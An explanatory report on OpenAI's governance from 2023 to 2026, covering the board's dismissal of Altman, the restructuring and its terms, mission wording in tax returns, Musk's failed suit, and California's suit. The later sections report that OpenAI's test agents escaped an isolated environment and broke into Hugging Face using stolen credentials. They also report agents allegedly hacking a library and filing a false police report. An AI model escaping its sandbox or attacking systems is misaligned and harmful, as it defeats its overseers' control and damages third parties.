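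Murati later testified under oath, in a recorded deposition, that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked if she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her complaint that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Her testimony is strong evidence because she had campaigned for his return in 2023, so she was hardly looking for reasons to remove him.

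The jury also heard former directors describe a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports one director's recorded testimony. Altman denied it, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider.

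The closest thing to an outside judgement was a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and had acted because of a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. O'Brien and Hadero reported that Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith.

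WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted, which goes further than the summary. A board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so the finding is compatible with both Altman's dismissal and his reinstatement. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not released the full report to employees, the press or the public.

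Judging by Toner's account and WilmerHale's findings, the directors probably would not have dismissed an honest chief executive who pursued the same strategy. The dismissal therefore seems to have started as a problem of trust, and it became an argument about the mission once the company's survival was in doubt. But trust and the mission are hard to separate at OpenAI, because the directors can't tell whether a chief executive's strategy serves the mission if he gives them false information about safety reviews.

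### Who could decide

The directors kept all their legal powers until they agreed to leave. Nobody changed the bylaws or overruled them in court that week, and no one else had a vote. But they could not make anyone work for the chief executive they chose. The employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could threaten to sue. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". Aprill and colleagues also concluded that Altman seemed to have amassed so much power that he, not the board, was in charge.

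At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. If so, Altman helped choose the people who were supposed to supervise him, and Nadella had a say in who ran the charity even though Microsoft had no vote on its board.

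The old directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman did not return to the board until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. The new board then added three other directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees. Of these changes, the hotline most directly addresses the old board's complaint, because it gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive.

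It is less clear whether a better-prepared board would also have lost. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience. They might have won if they had shown Microsoft and the staff their evidence on the first day. We can't tell from this one episode whether their power was weak or they used it badly.

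The number of signatures is also poor evidence of what the staff thought the mission required. Taylor later answered Toner's criticisms by citing the support of more than 95% of employees. Toner thought some had signed for the money, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because they feared retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, also described pressure to sign.

The outcome also does not prove that financial interests had captured the board. Many of Altman's supporters stood to gain financially from their reading of the mission, but the new directors had the same legal power to dismiss him as the old ones, and the state attorneys general could still intervene. The new directors did know, however, that most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had lost their seats.

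A more exact mission would not have stopped employees from threatening to leave, but a specific rule might have helped the directors explain their decision. If the bylaws had required Altman to notify the board before every major release, the directors could have pointed to the launch of ChatGPT, and employees could have checked whether he had broken the rule.

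## OpenAI's restructuring and its reworded mission, 2024 to 2026

After Sam Altman's return in November 2023, the nonprofit's board still had full legal control of OpenAI's business. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control and argued that its mission required the change. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who then negotiated detailed conditions for a milder restructuring.

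### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors had already given OpenAI a strong reason to restructure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit company without caps on profits. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, recounts this in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, quotes a court filing in which OpenAI wrote that some investors had insisted on terms such as "redemption of invested funds with interest" if it failed to simplify its capital structure. The directors could still conclude that the existing structure served humanity best, but OpenAI might then have had to repay billions, which put pressure on how they interpreted the mission even if none of them owned shares.

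OpenAI (2024) set out its plan on 27 December in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI's argument for restructuring was mostly about capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

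OpenAI also reinterpreted its mission in the post, writing that it had learned to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Under its 2018 Charter, OpenAI could one day complete its mission, and would count it as fulfilled even if others built AGI with its help, whereas a continuous objective has no end. A charity set up to eradicate smallpox can close when the disease is gone, but one set up to keep people healthy always needs income. OpenAI accordingly wrote that it had to become "an enduring company", which requires investors.

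Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside the business would let the business become a "normal company".

Not For Private Gain, an open letter to the two attorneys general, made the fullest case against the plan in April 2025. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because its purpose concerns how AGI turns out and no grant budget would give it as much influence over that. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay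 for other good works.

The comparison is a good one, but it depends on the nonprofit being able to use its control. In November 2023 it had tried to and failed, so that control was worth less in practice than on paper. Selling it, however, would end any chance of strengthening it.

The letter also showed that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. Investors may well want ordinary shares without a cap, but people regularly buy ordinary shares in companies whose founders choose the directors. The existing structure already let the board consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the mission, though the board could not put those interests above the mission.

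Later events supported the critics on this point. OpenAI ended up with ordinary shares and a nonprofit that appoints the directors, and two months after the restructuring the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to Ebrahim.

In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.

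### The May 2025 decision and the end of the profit cap

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the chair, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the two officials more credit, describing the change as following their "engagement and prompting".

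Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024. Her office notes that the beneficiaries she represents in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is therefore the closest thing OpenAI has to a superior who can correct its reading of the mission. Unlike the directors in 2023, she did not depend on the staff's goodwill.

OpenAI's managers may have had their own reasons to accept nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. Such rights can also protect a company from a hostile takeover, and Musk had become a possible bidder.

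The critics doubted that the nonprofit's "control" would have much effect. The old company's operating agreement had put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit could dismiss a director who favoured profit, but the replacement would have the same duty to balance and might feel bound to make the same choice. Protecting the mission would therefore require changing that duty as well as replacing directors.

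In the same announcement, Altman ended the profit cap. He wrote that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This change of belief is plausible, since competition tends to hold profits down. But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, a high cap costs investors little, so they have less reason to want it removed. Altman's explanation is more convincing for later investors, whose caps were much lower than the original 100 times the investment and could have limited their returns even in a crowded market.

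The nonprofit accepted a smaller share of profits if OpenAI is extremely successful in exchange for a larger share if its success is ordinary. Under the old terms, it reportedly owned about 2% of the business, plus all profits above the investors' caps. Once every investor had reached the cap, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar of profit. Under the new terms, its 26% stake entitles it to 26 cents of that dollar. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

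That money could do a great deal of good. But OpenAI had designed the cap for the case in which AGI produced almost unlimited wealth. Altman had once said that all that value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

OpenAI partly replaced the cap with a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not published how many shares the nonprofit would get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and presumably saw more of the terms than the public has. The critics add that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, even though its safety committee may have to slow the company down.

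### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

Control does not follow those percentages. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before, contains these terms:

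- The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. This lasts as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and only its own board can decide to give them up.
- On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
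- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

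Delaware secured largely the same commitments. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. When the restructuring closed, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI also agreed with two states that the company would publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out the mission. That agreement was already in place when Altman published a new list of principles in April 2026 that left out the Charter's promise to stop competing. But the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter, and *Not for Private Gain* argues that it would have to for the promise to be legally binding.

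### How much room the terms leave

The mission-only rule narrows the directors' discretion more than any other term. Suppose a model is ready for release, but testers want three more months, and the delay would cost $5 billion. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the stockholders' loss against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore that loss.

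But directors can still argue that the delay would harm the mission. A director who believes that OpenAI has to stay at the frontier can count the lost $5 billion as damage to humanity's interests. The rule stops directors from considering investors' interests for their own sake, but the mission is vague enough to let them consider investors' money as a means of achieving it.

The directors also have to decide what counts as a safety or security issue. The rule covers everything the safety committee does, but Not for Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly extend to other matters where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear whether a contract with the military counts. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's authority and to a separate contract for its "effective approval right" over the company,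 but OpenAI has published neither document.

The power to halt a release lets a small, named committee act on its own judgement, without first showing that a model has crossed a threshold or is AGI, although it does not make the mission any more exact. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others. He reported no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. This is good evidence that the power is real, although the public does not know when or why the committee used it.

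The committee's power to halt releases did not help with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have acted earlier if it had known enough. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The critics also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

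They rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, and the evidence hardly supports a stronger rating, since a serious security failure does not show that directors improperly considered profits. The testimony of Taylor, who chairs both boards, is more telling. He said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", although the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit.

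The amendment rule protects the mission against rewording, but the people who would propose a change are nearly all the same people who would approve it. Reinterpreting or redefining the mission requires no approval, because neither changes the text.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second Foundation-only director within a year. By early September 2026 OpenAI had not named one, but it had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. If he serves only on that board, his appointment meets Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. It may not meet California's, which refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already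 serving in October 2025.

California can challenge OpenAI's reading of these terms in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

However, the state officials who represent humanity in overseeing OpenAI answer to the voters of two states and have interests of their own. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state, the same notice it requires for changing the mission.

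### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

While lawyers negotiated over its structure, OpenAI also changed the mission statement on its tax return. US charities must describe their mission or most significant activities each year, and the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's answers for each tax year from 2016 to 2024.

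| Tax year | Purpose | Safety | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence about community and open sharing | The same | Included |
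| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | Included |
| 2021 | "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | The same, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" | Included |
| 2024 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Removed | Removed |

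Fortune (2026) counts six changes to the mission statement, but Willison's comparison shows six wordings, which means five changes. The 2021 edit deserves more attention than it has had. It changed OpenAI's stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to building the technology itself, which is a much narrower purpose than the Charter's.

Ebrahim noticed the last edit when the 2024 return became public in November 2025. He argues that by removing "safely" and the phrase about financial return, OpenAI signalled that it was putting profits ahead of product safety. He considers this especially serious because plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, alleging wrongful death and psychological manipulation. He adds that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

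The new wording in the 2024 tax return matches the mission in the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, apart from the Charter's definition of AGI. For about six years, OpenAI had given the public one mission and the tax authority another, and the 2024 return ended the mismatch. The word "safely" had also been in the tax filings for only two years. Because OpenAI had chosen the same wording seven years earlier, the edit probably doesn't reflect a decision in 2025 to care less about safety.

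Part of Ebrahim's criticism still holds. In the Charter, OpenAI followed the mission sentence with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and in the 2019 announcement it followed the sentence with "attempting to build safe AGI". On the tax return, the mission sentence appears alone. OpenAI dropped a reference to "safe AI technology" that had been there since 2016, though it could have kept it without any disadvantage.

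The phrase about financial return had been misleading for some time before OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI told the public in 2019 that it needed to raise investment capital, yet the phrase was still on its tax return for 2023. By then the company had been taking billions from Microsoft and selling products for years. OpenAI could answer that the phrase described the nonprofit, which has no shareholders, but deleting it still made the tax return more accurate.

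Ebrahim underrates the accountability that the October agreement provides. The attorneys general can enforce the safety committee's powers and the mission-only rule even without the word "safely" in the mission, because those terms mention safety themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so at least one enforcer reads safety into the mission statement.

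He also writes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control when it took a 26% stake. He confuses shares with control, since the nonprofit appoints every director whatever its stake. It did lose power in the restructuring, because it used to manage the whole business and now mainly chooses directors and oversees safety.

Ebrahim is more persuasive on the overlapping boards, because people who sit on both can hardly oversee themselves. He shows that regulators have asked for more in the past. When the Californian health plan Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation.

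### The postponed stock market listing

The restructuring gave OpenAI shares that it could sell to the public. In June 2026 it confidentially filed draft listing documents. Altman later ruled out a listing that year for safety reasons. Not For Private Gain cites reports of plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October, Altman said that OpenAI's mission and strong returns are compatible, but that the mission would come first if they conflicted (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI was willing to grow revenue more slowly than it could.

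Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. A falling share price would cost him little, which makes his promise easier to believe but also easier to make. His staff would lose more, and in 2023 they showed how much influence they have.

Altman's promise is also broader than the law requires. The directors have to put the mission first on safety and security, but on pricing or lobbying they only have to balance it against stockholders' interests. If he kept prices low for the sake of humanity and the shares collapsed, he would need the directors to agree that this was a fair balance.

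According to Not for Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove those directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, the Foundation's 26% stake at closing was not quite enough to block such a vote, but removing directors without its support would have required about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, less than 80% would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but knowing why shareholders had removed their predecessors could influence how they act.

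## Attempts to enforce OpenAI's mission in court

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, so no judge had to decide what its mission requires. Elon Musk asked a federal court to decide that in a lawsuit he filed in August 2024, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, but the state relied on laws that apply to any business.

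### Musk's claim that his gifts created a trust

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their money, but Musk argued that his gifts had created a *charitable trust*. Such a trust arises when someone hands over property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a legal duty to use it that way. Neither side has to use the word "trust", so a court may have to work out what they intended from emails, public statements and conduct.

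Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached this trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

To win on the trust claim, Elon Musk had to prove what purpose he gave the money for, that OpenAI accepted it on those terms, and that OpenAI later broke them. If the purpose was for AI to benefit humanity, OpenAI had clearly accepted it, because it had announced the same purpose itself. But a breach would be hard to prove, since OpenAI could answer that investors' money helped it to benefit humanity. A breach would be much easier to prove if the purpose was to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk would then need evidence that OpenAI had promised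 to remain one, and his own emails from 2017 show him negotiating for control of a for-profit version.

Musk relied on the narrower purpose. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he argued that Altman and Brockman had induced his donations by promising that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. On this view, a charity may own a business but must not come under its control. The comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenAI's nonprofit still has legal control of the company through its power to appoint the directors.

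OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). A charity must use even unconditional gifts for its stated purpose, but a donor usually needs a trust of his own to enforce that duty.

Altman and Brockman also told the jury that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and sued only after he had started a competitor. Musk's motives don't affect whether OpenAI breached a trust, but he had no signed agreement to show jurors, and his motives could affect whether they believed his account of what OpenAI had promised him.

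Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial without deciding who was right. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. OpenAI twice asked her to end the case, arguing that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing over a breach of charitable trust. It noted that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Both times, the judge ruled that this was a factual dispute and left it to the jury.

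### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors had an advisory role because Musk's main claims were of a kind that judges decide. The first question on their verdict form was whether he had brought his charitable trust claim too late. They found that he had, and that his unjust enrichment claim was also too late. Under the form's instructions, they were then to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a trust or unjustly enriched itself, according to the Mondaq legal article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and also found for Microsoft because of the time limit.

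The judge accepted the verdict that day, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and formally adopted it in an order on 20 May. She was already hearing evidence about what OpenAI might owe when the jurors finished. Musk's damages expert had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave.

Both sides then claimed more than the jury had found. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision "substantive" and said it confirmed that OpenAI was a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Calling it substantive was reasonable, because the jurors had to compare Musk's account of the timing with OpenAI's, and they rejected his. But they did not decide what kind of organisation OpenAI is.

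Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury made no such finding. A verdict that a claim was brought too late does not decide whether the claim had merit. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose".

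Musk promised to appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the trial court has finished with the whole case. Gonzalez Rogers had left Musk's competition and false-advertising claims for a second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against him and xAI. On 19 May Musk asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal at once. As of 10 August, according to Mondaq, she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

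An appeal court may never consider the verdict, because the judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the entire dispute. According to the University of Western Australia commentary, an appeal would probably address a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

### When a gradual change becomes a breach

The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The August 2021 date applied to the trust claim and fell three years before he filed the federal suit. The table compares that date with the main steps in OpenAI's change.

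| Step | Date | Position when Musk sued in August 2024 | Why a donor might have waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves most of its staff to a capped-profit company | March 2019 | Too late | The nonprofit kept control, and the company's first duty was to the Charter |
| Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2019 | Too late | Microsoft got no vote on the nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft and starts charging other users | Autumn 2020 | Too late | The income could pay for research |
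| Microsoft invests $10 billion | 2023 | In time | The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI announces a plan to end nonprofit control | December 2024 | Had not happened | It was only a plan, and OpenAI dropped it |
| OpenAI completes its restructuring | October 2025 | Had not happened | Two attorneys general had negotiated the terms |

Musk singled out Microsoft's 2023 investment because, he said, it removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI did not formally end the caps until 2025, but under the 2023 deal Microsoft's cap was due to rise every year, which made it a weak limit.

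If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have had a strong defence, because it could have cited the profit cap, the nonprofit's control and the duty to the Charter as evidence that it was still pursuing its mission. A donor who waited to see whether those protections worked could be told in 2024 that the time to sue had run out. When an organisation reinterprets its purpose in small steps, a lawsuit may therefore always be either too early or too late.

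A court could avoid this problem by treating each step as a separate breach with its own time limit for suing, as courts sometimes do when a duty continues for years. Musk could then have sued over the 2023 investment alone, but he would have had to show that it was a breach in itself. By then OpenAI had been selling products and taking Microsoft's money for more than two years, so the investment looks like a much smaller departure from how it operated in 2022 than from how it operated in 2015.

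Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable because witnesses forget, and because OpenAI would have had great difficulty raising money if any early donor could challenge its structure decades later. Musk also knew far more than most donors. He took part in the 2017 talks about a for-profit, and Altman sent him a draft of the 2019 announcement. In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jurors could reasonably conclude that he knew enough to sue before August 2021. A donor who had seen only OpenAI's public assurances would have had a better excuse for waiting.

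A more exact statement of purpose would have made the date of the breach easier to settle. If OpenAI's founding document had said that it would never offer stakes to investors, the breach would have happened in March 2019, and the deadline to sue would have been clear.

California's attorney general has ten years under state law to sue over a breach of charitable trust, longer than a donor has, so he could in principle challenge the 2019 structure until 2029. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked him to act, accusing OpenAI of allowing people to divert its charitable assets "for private profit". Rob Bonta, the attorney general, chose to negotiate. When OpenAI restructured, he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions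 to ensure that the company would use its charitable assets "for their intended purpose". That agreement would make it awkward for him to argue in court that the structure breaches the mission.

Musk had named Bonta as a party in his own lawsuit against OpenAI. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked to be dismissed, citing the state's immunity from suit in federal court and arguing that there was no valid claim against him. Neither ground depends on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

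### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were allegedly involved.

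Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company beneath it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by any state over the cyberattacks. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI thwarted his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

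The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets officials act against a *public nuisance*, something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK lists the same two claims. Neither claim rests on charity law, OpenAI's mission or the October 2025 agreement, even though one defendant is a charity. In the opening paragraphs, Attorney General Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business".

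Bonta accuses OpenAI of having a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This resembles the critics' complaint that OpenAI has neglected its mission, but in this lawsuit Bonta uses it to explain why the attack happened. The state could win without proving anything about what benefits humanity.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In September the company adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents even when it was unsure how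 much they mattered.

If every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI may be better able to show that its testing was no worse than usual, but it would still have to answer the charge that it misled people about its own safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta's figure of "80 known incidents" comes from OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

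The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted every user whom OpenAI had misled, a million users would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring the company to test its models safely. Such an order could bind OpenAI more tightly than its mission does, because a judge could punish the company for violating the order.

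Private groups are also trying to use the same law against AI developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit, lists four organisations as plaintiffs and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that AI agents tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Google and Meta are ordinary businesses, so the law applies to developers whatever purpose they have adopted. But private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult for groups that campaign on behalf of the public.

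### Proving that a statement was false

Two of OpenAI's public assurances show why Bonta had an easier case to build than Musk. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times.

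To show that the first assurance was misleading, the state needs to prove what OpenAI said, what was happening in its tests at the time, and that the difference was likely to deceive people. It doesn't have to prove that anybody at OpenAI meant to lie, and it can use OpenAI's monitoring records as evidence. If agents attacked another company for more than two days and OpenAI learned of it from the victim, "constant oversight" is hard to defend. The date of the breach is also much clearer, because the state can compare each assurance with the tests OpenAI was running at the time.

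The second assurance is almost impossible to disprove. A court would have to decide what serving humanity requires, whether rapid development might serve it in the long run, and perhaps whether OpenAI's managers sincerely believed that it would. A breach of the October 2025 agreement's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions would be easier to prove than that, but harder than the falsity of the first assurance. Bonta would need evidence of what the directors were thinking about, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law he can concentrate on what OpenAI said and did.

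Other terms of the agreement are easier to check. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. It also claims that OpenAI's behaviour over the year proved it would not put its mission ahead of profits, but that claim can't be verified by checking board membership and dates.

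Safety statements can be vague too. According to the complaint, OpenAI also promised "robust monitoring", but OpenAI could argue that "robust" is *puffery*, a legal term for praise too general for anyone to rely on. A developer that fears this kind of lawsuit might make fewer specific promises about safety. The public would then know less about its testing, and a court would have fewer statements to compare with the facts.

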